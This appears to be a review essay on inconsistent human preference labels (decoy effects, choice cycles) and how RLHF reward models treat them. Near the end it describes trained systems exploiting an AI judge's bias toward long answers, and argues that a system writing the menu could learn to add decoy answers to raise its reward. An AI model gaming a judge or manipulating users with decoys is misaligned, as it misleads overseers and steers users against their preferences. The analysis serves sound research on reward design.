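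Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small mazes with rewards in some of the squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version with random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to model how an agent planned, then used it to infer the rewards. Because of the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes, and also assumed either that the rewards in some mazes are known or that the agent is close to optimal.

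They measured success by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Assume that the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

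Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network introduced errors of its own. For the perfectly rational agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the network that was given some known rewards recovered 87%.

The method that learned everything from scratch was the best at predicting behaviour. In new mazes it predicted 72% of the rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. So a developer can't choose between explanations of labelers' choices by picking the one that predicts the most choices.

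*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proved a narrower version of the impossibility result for pairwise choices. Later methods have relied on extra information, similar to the mazes with known rewards. For example, Horter and colleagues (2026) needed questions with known answers to set up their method, but a developer has no known answers for attraction effects.

### Changing the question to fit the model

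Another approach keeps the model fixed and changes how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026). Players lose points for each move and gain points for reaching a destination. The researchers taught people the scoring, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

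Two natural ways to compare the paths are to add up the points each one earned and to measure how far each one departed from the best possible decisions, which the researchers call regret. A path that turns back to collect a coin might earn more points in three moves than one that heads straight for the destination, but reflect worse decisions. A reward model trained on people's answers has to assume that they used one method or the other.

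Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to use a particular method:

- **Showing the numbers.** With about 40 people in each group, displaying either the points or the regret for each path moved people's answers significantly towards that method.
- **Training.** With 10 people in each group, teaching either method also had a significant effect. When people then moved to a different game, those trained to add up points still did so more than untrained people, but training in regret had no detectable effect, perhaps because it was tiring.
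- **Rewording the question.** With nine people in each group, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or one about decision-making. Asking about immediate outcomes had a small but significant effect. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They hoped people would judge each path by the points it earned and the position it led to, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

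In the game, changing the question can fairly be called measuring preferences rather than shaping them. Everyone had learned the same scoring, so a person who changed her answer when the question changed hadn't acquired new values but was answering a different question about the same reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that labels are best understood as survey responses, and "Which do you prefer?" is a vague survey question, so making it more precise is ordinary good practice.

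Answers that fit the taught method more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. People trained to add up points gave answers that fit that method much more closely, but reward models trained on their answers performed worse than models trained on the control group's. The researchers attribute this to difficulty identifying the reward from total points. They could detect the problem only because they knew the true scoring.

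When people compare two poems or two pieces of advice, a developer has no record of their true reward to check the answers against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their reward, not the reward itself, but in these cases the developer can't tell which has changed. They also say a developer might want people to follow a model because it is easier to compute with, even if another model describes them better. That is a sensible engineering goal, but labels collected this way are not evidence that the convenient model was right. If a developer told Sen's dinner guest to choose fruit without considering how much was left, her choices would satisfy IIA, and a system trained on them would take the last apple.

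For an attraction effect, the developer could tell labelers to compare the target and competitor as if the decoy weren't there, which would probably restore the competitor's lead. Or she could tell them to use anything they learn about the other answers from the decoy, which would probably favour the target. Either instruction might produce consistent data, but to choose between them she has to decide whether the decoy's influence was a mistake, which is what she wanted to learn from the data.

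## Whether people stand by their inconsistent choices

A developer who can't tell from the data whether the decoy's influence was a mistake can ask the labeler. The developer can point out that the labeler picked the competitor from two answers but the target once the decoy was added, then let her change either choice. If she makes the two choices consistent, at least one of them was a mistake by her own standard. If she understands the conflict and keeps both, the comparison with the decoy may be part of what she values.

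Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) built the experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* around this criterion. They call a violation of a rule such as transitivity a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood the rule and what her choices imply. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" in reversing one of his own preferences.

The criterion applies whether someone revises a choice because it was a slip or because she hadn't compared the options properly. But keeping a choice doesn't prove that it expresses a value. The film-goer who can't admit that she wants to avoid the companion, for example, might well keep her cycle, because seeing the conflict doesn't give her an excuse.

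### An experiment in three stages

Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which rules they wanted to follow. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. Under the IIA rule, for example, if a participant picked black from black, grey and white, the experimenters would pick black for them from black and grey. Participants who rejected the rule would make the second choice themselves. The experimenters paid each participant for one randomly selected decision, so it made sense to accept only rules that would always give them a good choice.

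For both IIA and transitivity, 83% of participants accepted the rule. To check whether people would accept anything an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of IIA, someone who picks black from all three gets grey from the pair. Only 12% accepted this, and 11% accepted the opposite of transitivity.

Participants then answered 33 questions about which lottery they preferred. Among people who had accepted each rule, 38% violated IIA at least once and 43% violated transitivity. Across all six rules in the study, people who had accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who had rejected it.

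In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of IIA | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% | 5% |
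| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

Most violations of IIA and transitivity were mistakes by this criterion. People rarely changed their choices to fit the opposite rules, so they weren't just following whatever rule they were shown.

### Decoys and cycles among the conflicts

Three of the four IIA questions tested the attraction effect. The competitor was a 40% chance of $6 and the target was a 20% chance of $10. The decoy was a 20% chance of $7, a 15% chance of $10 or a 15% chance of $7, all clearly worse than the target. In their appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck list 52 conflicts from these questions. People changed their choices to satisfy IIA in 41 of them and kept their conflicting choices in nine.

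This is the most direct evidence that people disown choices affected by a decoy, but it has some weaknesses. The 52 conflicts include cases where someone switched away from the target when the decoy appeared, which violates IIA but isn't an attraction effect. Participants also chose from the pair only once, and the experimenters compared that choice with all four larger menus, so one careless pick from the pair could create four conflicts. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that only 35 people produced the IIA conflicts.

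The results also combine two ways of satisfying IIA that have opposite implications for a reward model. Suppose someone picked the competitor from the pair and the target from the larger menu. The target should get the higher score if she switches to it in the pair, but the competitor should get the higher score if she switches to it in the larger menu. The developer therefore needs to know which choice she changed.

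The transitivity results are weaker evidence about choice cycles than the table suggests. Only nine of the 41 conflicts came from comparing three lotteries in pairs, and people changed their choices to fit the rule in five of those. The other 32 came from a series of choices between one lottery and a sure amount, which ranged from $14 to $16.50. Suppose someone takes $14.50 over the lottery but takes the lottery over $15. Since she presumably prefers $15 to $14.50, her preferences form a cycle. People corrected 22 of these 32, which isn't surprising, because it is hard to think of a reason to stand by such choices. A cycle among three answers with different strengths would be easier to defend.

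### A replication with a much smaller effect

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one rule at a time, testing whether people changed their choices to fit a rule more often than to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically significant for IIA and transitivity but not for the other four rules, so they conclude that people see only violations of these two as mistakes.

That conclusion is too strong for at least one of the other rules. Consistency requires a person to make the same choice when she faces the same question again. People corrected 79% of their violations of this rule, about the same as for IIA, but only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which Bayle and colleagues acknowledge left too few cases for a useful comparison. The other three rules are harder to apply to a pair of lotteries, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not have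 recognised their violations even with an explanation.

They then ran a new experiment on IIA with 451 people in the United States, who took part online. This time each test of IIA had its own pair of lotteries, so one careless pick couldn't create several conflicts. The results pointed in the same direction as the original, but the effect was much smaller:

| | Original laboratory study | Online replication |
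|---|---|---|
| Accepted IIA | 83% | 78% |
| Accepted the opposite of IIA | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of IIA violations a person corrected | 71% | 21% |
| Average share for the opposite rule | 17% | 7% |

Bayle and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, because people corrected significantly more violations of IIA than of its nonsensical opposite. But on average, people did not change their choices to fit IIA in about four-fifths of their violations. By Nielsen and Rehbeck's criterion, then, the experiment doesn't show that most violations were mistakes.

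The study doesn't show that people stood by their inconsistent choices, either. Since 78% accepted IIA and 51% accepted its opposite, at least 29% must have accepted both, even though the two rules always require opposite choices. Many participants must have misunderstood the rules or paid little attention, and people who skim the rules will probably skim the conflicts too. This matters to developers because labelers who work quickly online may resemble these participants more than the students in the laboratory.

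### Violations that people appear to intend

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transitivity and three other rules. They judged almost 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret intentional. For transitivity alone, the figure was 73%. They didn't test IIA or use decoys, so their results don't bear directly on the attraction effect.

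They ran their experiment in Bonn in 2022, with 237 people in the main analysis. They followed Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but made several changes, partly to give people a fairer chance to reject a rule:

- They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look more sensible by contrast. Acceptance of transitivity was 68%, compared with 83% in the original study.
- They called the rules "choice assistants". When someone's choices conflicted with a rule, they told her what the assistant would have chosen but didn't call her choices inconsistent.
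- They let everyone review all their choices, including people who had rejected a rule or never broken it.
- They used lotteries that might give people a reason to break a rule, such as avoiding regret, and described them in a way that showed which prizes would occur together.

One set of lotteries shows how someone might defend a cycle:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
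| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

As in regret theory, she might choose B over A because B can pay €14 when A pays €5, C over B because C can pay €9 when B pays €3, and A over C because A can pay €24 when C pays €9.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person still breaks the rule after reviewing her choices and doesn't want the rule to choose for her. They call it a mistake if she has corrected her choices and does want the rule to choose for her. Their percentages imply that 67 people violated transitivity, 30 intentionally and 11 by mistake, while 26 fitted neither description. Intentional violators were therefore 73% of the people who fitted one of the two descriptions, but only 45% of everyone who violated transitivity.

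### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from which people the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. This excluded people who rejected transitivity from the start, who are the most likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues made the same exclusion, the share of transitivity violations that were intentional fell from 73% to 43%.

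How the lotteries appeared on the screen doesn't seem to explain the rest. Herweg and colleagues recruited another 112 people and used Nielsen and Rehbeck's display, which doesn't show which prizes occur together. The intentional share for transitivity was 83%. In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) also applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's counting method to this group. Of the 42 transitivity conflicts, people left 64% unresolved and dropped the rule in 31%. They never changed their choices to fit the rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did so in 66% of conflicts.

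The type of conflict is a more likely explanation. All the transitivity conflicts in Bonn involved cycles among three lotteries, while most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's involved a lottery and a series of sure amounts. People may be willing to correct a pointless cycle but not one that reflects a trade-off. Nielsen and Rehbeck's nine conflicts among three lotteries are too few to test this. The softer wording may also have mattered, since people told that their choices are inconsistent have more reason to change them.

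Herweg and colleagues' definition of an intentional violation also has a weakness, because people can meet it just by leaving their decisions unchanged. If someone declines the choice assistant, breaks transitivity and then revises none of her decisions, the violation counts as intentional. It counts as a mistake only if she goes back and changes something. Across the four rules, about 71% of intentional violations came from people who ended with the same view of the rule they started with. These people may have considered the rule twice and rejected it both times, or they may have clicked through the last stage without reconsidering.

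People may decline a rule without disagreeing with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone may expect to follow the rule anyway, and that people generally dislike having choices made for them. Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about fatigue by pointing out that people changed their view of the rule in 29% of intentional violations, compared with 3% of mistakes. So some people did reconsider and reject a rule, but we can't tell from this how many of the others had thought about it.

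### Revising a quick choice

In *Fast then slow* (2023), Crosetto and Gaudeul studied how people revise choices involving a decoy when they aren't presented with any rule. They report that the attraction effect first rises and then falls as people revise their quick choices. This fits the limited-attention view, since people may start with the easy comparison between target and decoy and correct themselves after examining the competitor.

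Nielsen and Rehbeck object that if people revise without seeing that their choices conflict, we can't tell whether they favour the original choice or the new one. The objection has less force against Crosetto and Gaudeul's study because their task had an objectively best answer. A change that moves someone closer to it is an improvement, whichever choice they say they favour.

For the same reason, we can learn less from the experiment about choices between two acceptable answers to a question. A labeler who switches back to the competitor after a minute may have noticed a strength she had missed, or she may have stopped using what she learned about the target from the decoy. Still, a developer could learn something by recording labelers' first and final choices. If the decoy's influence disappears when labelers have time to revise, few of them value the target more because of the decoy.

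### Whether a revision reveals a preference or creates one

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as better evidence of what people want because people make them with strictly more information. This is a good argument if the new information is about the options. But in their experiment, people had already seen the lotteries' prizes and odds, and the new information was that their choices broke a rule.

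A sensible-looking rule is itself an argument for revising, and Daniel Benjamin and colleagues objected in 2021 that participants saw no argument on the other side. Other researchers have presented both sides when studying independence, a rule that requires your preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against following a rule of this kind, and violations persisted. They had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse found the same in 2024 and 2025 with larger samples and real payments. A developer who shows labelers a statement of IIA should also show them a case like Sen's dinner guest, who has a good reason to break it.

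IIA is also easier to accept for lotteries than for AI answers. Taking the last piece of fruit can be rude, but manners don't affect a choice between lotteries, and people who can see a lottery's odds learn nothing more about it from a decoy. A person who accepts IIA for money might therefore reject it for fruit or for advice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants knew that the rules would apply only to lotteries, so their acceptance of IIA is little evidence that labelers would want it applied to their judgements of poems.

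Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment on independence with 500 people, who also took tests of reflection that use questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among people who had broken the rule, those with above-average scores were less likely to side with it afterwards: 27% changed their choices to fit the rule and 30% dropped it. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the rule. If people revised because they were thinking more clearly, we might expect the opposite pattern. The result covers only one rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that it is hard to interpret, but it doesn't support the idea that careful thinkers converge on consistency.

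One participant wrote that her inconsistent choices were the ones she had found hardest to make, and that she then switched them all to what the rule would pick. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a rule to settle difficult decisions. If she did so, her revised choices were new decisions rather than reports of preferences she had all along, and she might have chosen differently if the screen had shown a different rule.

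The problem is worse if the labeler had no opinion to begin with. A 2026 paper argues that some human feedback on AI outputs doesn't reflect a stable opinion. A labeler may have no view about which of two poems is better until someone asks her to choose. If her choices then conflict, she will probably be happy to change one, because neither mattered to her. The criterion would count the conflict as a mistake, even though she had no preference to be mistaken about. A reward model trained on her revised choice would learn a preference that the questioning had produced.

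A developer can check whether labelers' resolutions reflect stable preferences by repeating the whole procedure with the same people some weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Suppose 100 labelers resolve an attraction effect by settling on either the target or the competitor. If their answers reflect stable preferences, nearly all should settle on the same option the second time. If they have no opinion and choose at random, only about 50 will.

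Standing by a choice can also be weak evidence that the choice was genuine. In studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option she rejected and see whether she notices. A 2026 study did this with annotators' preferences and found that they often missed the swap. Suppose annotators stand by 90% of the choices they made and 60% of the swapped ones. If we had no idea which of two answers an annotator chose, learning that she stood by one would raise its probability only from 50% to 60%.

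Participants in the revision experiments relied less on memory because they could see the options and judge them again. We still don't know what guides their revisions, but a developer could use swaps to find out. Suppose a labeler picks the competitor both with and without the decoy, and the developer then shows her a false record in which she picked the target from the larger menu. If she has a stable preference, she should change that choice back to the competitor. If she is just as likely to resolve the conflict by changing her choice in the pair to the target, she is making the record consistent rather than recovering her preference. The developer would have to tell her about the deception afterwards and keep the altered answers out of the training data.

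## What each classification does to the trained system

A developer who can't tell whether labelers would stand by their inconsistent choices still has to turn those choices into a reward. We can see how much her decision matters by following the 70% cycle through each treatment. Suppose the system gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% before training.

### A tie, an arbitrary winner or an even mixture

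If the developer treats the cycle as random error and fits a Bradley–Terry model, all three outputs get the same score. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original system. If $q_y$ is the original probability of output $y$, $s_y$ its score and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, the best system gives each output with probability proportional to

$$q_y\, e^{s_y/\lambda}$$

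Equal scores therefore leave the system at 50%, 30% and 20%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) points out that chance in training will probably break such a tie by giving one option a slightly higher reward, and the system will then favour that option although it is no better. With 200 labels per pair, a chance difference of about 0.1 between two scores is typical. If C gets that advantage over both rivals and $\lambda$ is 0.05, its odds against each rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share rises from 20% to 65%.

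Filtering produces a strict ranking instead. If the filter deletes the choice of C over A, then A has one win, B has a win and a loss, and C has one loss, so their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With the same penalty, the system gives A almost every time. If the filter had deleted a different choice, the system would give B or C.

A general preference model keeps the cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each output a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the log odds of choosing an output at $(a_1, a_2)$ over one at $(b_1, b_2)$ are

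$$a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every output has the same second coordinate. If that coordinate is 1, the formula reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, a difference of scores.

To represent the cycle, we place the three vectors 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87):

- A over B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
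- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Log odds of about 0.87 correspond to a choice probability of 70.4%. Multiplying them by 0.98 lowers the probability to about 70%, and Zhang and colleagues' model learns a multiplier of this kind from the prompt. With enough dimensions, the model's vectors for the outputs can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. To compare ten outputs, the model processes each one once, whereas a model that reads two outputs side by side has to process 45 pairs.

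A general preference model gives the system no single number to maximise, so training needs another goal. Suppose two systems each produce an output and the labeler picks one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither system can raise its win rate by changing how often it gives each output. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities with which one system gives A, B and C. Its win rate depends on what the other does:

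- against a rival that always gives A: 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.7*c*
- against a rival that always gives B: 0.7*a* + 0.5*b* + 0.3*c*
- against a rival that always gives C: 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* + 0.5*c*

The three win rates add up to 1.5, because *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. A system can therefore guarantee a win rate of at least 50% only if all three equal 50%. Setting the win rate against A to 50% gives *b* = *c*, and doing the same for B gives *a* = *c*. So the system gives each output one third of the time.

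| Treatment | What the system gives | How often the labeler would prefer the strongest single rival |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Bradley–Terry scores | A 50%, B 30%, C 20%, as before | 54% (always C) |
| Deleting the choice of C over A | A almost always | 70% (always C) |
| Nash training | Each a third of the time | 50% (any of them) |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash training approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, using probabilities that no other option or mixture can beat on average. They argue that an even mixture is the right response when three people's rankings form a cycle, but it isn't clearly right when one person's choices do. If her cycle comes from failing to notice C's weaknesses, A may be the best answer, in which case she should get it every time.

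Even if a cycle reflects the labeler's values, an even mixture of the answers can be wrong. The labeler who objected to unnecessary bluntness chose in a cycle among a blunt answer, a vague one and a long, gentle one. A system that can write all three should never give her the blunt answer, because the gentle one makes bluntness unnecessary. It should give her the vague answer, which she prefers to the gentle one. Nash training would instead give her each answer a third of the time. The model has recorded her pairwise choices perfectly, but not the reason that would settle the choice among all three.

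Zhang and colleagues prove that the *average* of the systems from every round of their training approaches the equilibrium. But in a cycle, the system can keep changing from round to round. A system that mostly gives A shifts towards C, which beats A, then towards B and back to A. A developer would normally deploy the system from the last round, which may be far from an even mixture of the three.

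### What the gains in accuracy show

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models and general preference models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Among models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, Bradley–Terry had an accuracy of 74.85% and the best general preference model had 82.29%. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the accuracies were 90.56% and 91.90%.

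Each test item has one better answer and one worse answer, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. The gain can't have come from representing cycles in the test data, because the test can't contain any, so it doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic. The vectors may have handled inconsistent training labels better, or the extra dimensions may have made the model easier to train.

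Zhang and colleagues tested cycles separately, and their model predicted 100% of the choices. Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63%, and a model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right. The researchers built these cycles from answers that already had separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. A labeler who knew which quality to judge would not have produced a cycle. The test shows that the model can store a cycle, regardless of what produced it.

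On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a system's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, systems trained with the general preference model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 main comparisons. After a correction for answer length, they did worse in 10 of the 12. In one case their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 under Bradley–Terry. A more flexible preference model can be at least as effective at training a system to exploit a judge's biases, such as a bias toward longer answers.

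In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each output an ordinary score as well as a vector. The log odds of choosing one output over another are the difference between their scores plus a cyclic part calculated from their vectors, much like the split of the Chatbot Arena votes. They argue that vectors alone are bad at representing an output that beats everything in a cycle. In two dimensions, an output beats those whose vectors lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its own. Three outputs in a cycle surround the centre, so no half turn covers them all, and so no fourth output can beat all three. More dimensions help, but no fixed number is enough for every cycle. In the hybrid, a fourth output can beat all three if its score is high enough.

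On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four, the best hybrid using the smaller language model scored 57.63%, compared with 55.93% for Bradley–Terry and 56.40% for the best general preference model. With the larger language model, the scores were 70.95%, 70.10% and 70.08%. The general preference model's large advantage on the earlier benchmark mostly disappeared.

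The hybrid's gain is hard to attribute to cycles because a single score could get every item right here too. Design details unrelated to cycles also changed the results by similar amounts. For example, letting the vectors vary in length lowered the average by 0.97 points in one version of the larger model and raised it by 0.58 in another. The cyclic part works as intended only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that they did not. They acknowledge that this part may therefore have picked up some ordinary ranking information.

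Their best training method also gives the cyclic part reduced weight. In the first of three rounds it doubles the weight on scores and ignores cycles, and by the third round the cyclic part still has only 42% of its full weight. On Arena-Hard, with the smaller preference model, this method reached a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for training on Bradley–Terry scores. These are useful engineering results, but they would be much the same if the cycles in the training labels were mistakes.

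### When the inconsistency comes from pooling

When labels from different annotators are pooled, treating their disagreement as noise amounts to choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when every pair is equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their total wins, a rule known as the Borda count.

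Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training can rank the majority's first choice second. In their example, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Training therefore puts red first, although 60% of people prefer blue to red. Without green, it would have put blue first.

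Green acts as a decoy. Everyone prefers red to green, but two people prefer green to blue. So the trained reward shows an attraction effect even though all five people choose consistently.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this rarely matters in practice, because developers usually collect one label per pair. If every pair has exactly one label and some output wins all its comparisons, the fitted model ranks that output first, because every other output has lost at least once and so has fewer wins.

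The guarantee covers the labels the developer happened to collect, which may not match the majority. In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each pair.

- Blue wins both its comparisons 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.
- Red wins both 0.4 × 1 = 40% of the time.
- The labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%, and all three colours get the same score.

Training is therefore slightly more likely to put red first than blue, the true majority winner. If the developer can afford several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This ranks outputs by how many others they beat, so blue comes first if the votes reflect the whole group. The 70% cycle still ends in a three-way tie under this method.

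Counting wins also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, while the few who need the grants need them badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. No method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

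They also measured what happens when a developer pools two standards of judgement. In one dataset, labelers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 3.7% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A standard model trained on both sets of labels did so on 25.1%. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end did so on 13.4%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Much of the apparent noise came from labelers applying two different standards, and treating it as noise made the reward model less safe.

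### Scores that depend on the menu

A fixed score or vector for each output can't represent an attraction effect, because adding a decoy changes the choice between two outputs that haven't changed. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents a model in which each option on the menu can raise or lower every other option's score. The model adds up the influences on each option and applies softmax to get the choice probabilities.

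In the running example, the decoy raises the log odds of choosing the target over the competitor from −0.41 to 0.20, an increase of 0.61. With this number, the model can reproduce the choices made both with and without the decoy.

Limiting the influences to pairs of options keeps the model small. For ten options, Seshadri and colleagues' model has 89 free parameters, compared with nine for softmax with fixed scores and 4,097 for a model that allows any pattern of choice from every menu. But these influences can't be identified from menus that are all the same size, so a reward model can't learn about decoys from the usual pairwise datasets.

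In surveys of how people travel to work and to shops around San Francisco, the data clearly violated IIA, and the model predicted new choices better than softmax did. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to options described by their features, so a model can make predictions about options it hasn't seen. It splits an option's score into a part that doesn't depend on the menu, a part for each other option on it, a part for each pair of other options, and so on. An attraction effect is then a positive term that the decoy adds to the target's score.

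Rewarding this term may be harmful, even though predicting it is harmless. Suppose the system writes the whole menu, and its reward is the score of whichever answer the user picks. Without a decoy, the target scores 0, the competitor scores 0.41, and the user picks the competitor 60% of the time, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.41, or 0.24. If the system adds a decoy, a bad answer that nobody picks, the target's score rises to 0.61 and the user picks the target 55% of the time. The average reward more than doubles, to 0.55 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 0.41, or 0.52.

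The choice data don't support this reward. They show only that the decoy changes the gap between target and competitor by 0.61, so a developer who compares scores across menus is relying on a convention about which score changed. Lowering the competitor's score by 0.61 and leaving the target's alone would predict the same choices, but the average reward would fall to −0.09, and the system would learn to avoid decoys.

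Some reward schemes create an incentive to add decoys without any such convention. If a company rewards an assistant whenever a customer picks the company's most expensive plan, adding a decoy could raise the share of customers who pick it from 40% to 55%. Rewarding the system separately for each answer it writes removes this incentive, because the decoy earns a low reward and training discourages it.

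This argument relies on arithmetic rather than observations of a trained system. *DeepHalo* lists language model alignment as a use of choice models, but its experiments measure how well its model predicts choices. Still, the longer answers in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrate how training can exploit whatever a judge responds to.

Using the full model for prediction but removing all the menu terms before training discards some terms that matter, such as the one for the dinner guest's reluctance to take the last apple. It does correct for the attraction effect, restoring the competitor's lead if the two-answer menu is the baseline. But Seshadri and colleagues also fitted their model to a task in which people had to pick the photograph least like the other two, so the right answer depended entirely on the menu. The developer therefore has to decide term by term what to remove,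 and can't tell from the fitted numbers whether a term reflects a norm or a mistake.

### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a way to rank options without explaining inconsistent choices. They rank *x* above *y* only if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available. If her choices conflict, they leave the two options unranked.

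For the attraction effect, this leaves the target and the competitor unranked, because she picks each of them when the other is available. Both rank above the decoy, which she never picks. A system trained on this ranking would learn to avoid the decoy but not to favour either of the other two.

How the rule ranks the outputs in the 70% cycle depends on how literally we apply it. Taken literally, the rule ranks nothing, because she sometimes picks each output over each of the others. If we treat her majority choices as definite picks but have data on only the three pairs, no choice contradicts any other, and the rule ranks the outputs in a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking can't contain a cycle, but the proof assumes that we know what she would pick from every menu.

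Suppose she picks A when all three outputs are available. This contradicts her choice of C over A, so the rule drops that comparison and keeps A over B and B over C. Whichever output she picks from the three, the rule drops the one comparison which that output lost. Her pick gives the developer a reason to delete one comparison rather than another, which the pairwise data alone couldn't provide.

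Unlike an ordinary ranking, the rule's result leaves A and C unranked. But any scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. A standard reward model would therefore replace the developer's caution about A and C with a confident preference for A.

Under this rule, a single careless choice can remove a ranking that a thousand others support, and more data can only make the ranking less complete. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options, but the analyst must then decide what counts as a mistake. The rule also keeps any mistake that people make consistently, as they might with the question about Linda, because no choice contradicts it.

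### Discarding a value or rewarding an error

Wrongly rewarding an attraction effect can lead to far more wrong choices than wrongly ignoring one. Suppose that 1 menu in 100 contains a decoy by chance, and that a decoy changes 15 choices in 100. If the decoy's influence reflects a value and the developer ignores it, she gets about 15 choices in 10,000 wrong. If the influence is an error and she rewards it, the system may learn to put a decoy in every menu, which would change 1,500 choices in 10,000. If each wrong choice is equally bad, she should reward the influence only if she is at least 99% sure that it reflects a value.

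Discarding is not always safer, because a system that controls the menu can also exploit a value that its reward leaves out. If the developer treats the dinner guest's norm against taking the last apple as noise and scores an apple above nothing, the system will take it every time, however rarely the guest faced that choice in the data. Similarly, a developer who ignores the labeler's objection to unnecessary bluntness may get a system that is always blunt.

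Both mistakes are harmful because the developer gives the system a reason to favor one option over the other. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids this for the disputed pairs by leaving them unranked, both taking the apple versus taking nothing and the target versus the competitor. The system therefore learns neither to follow the guest's manners nor to override them.

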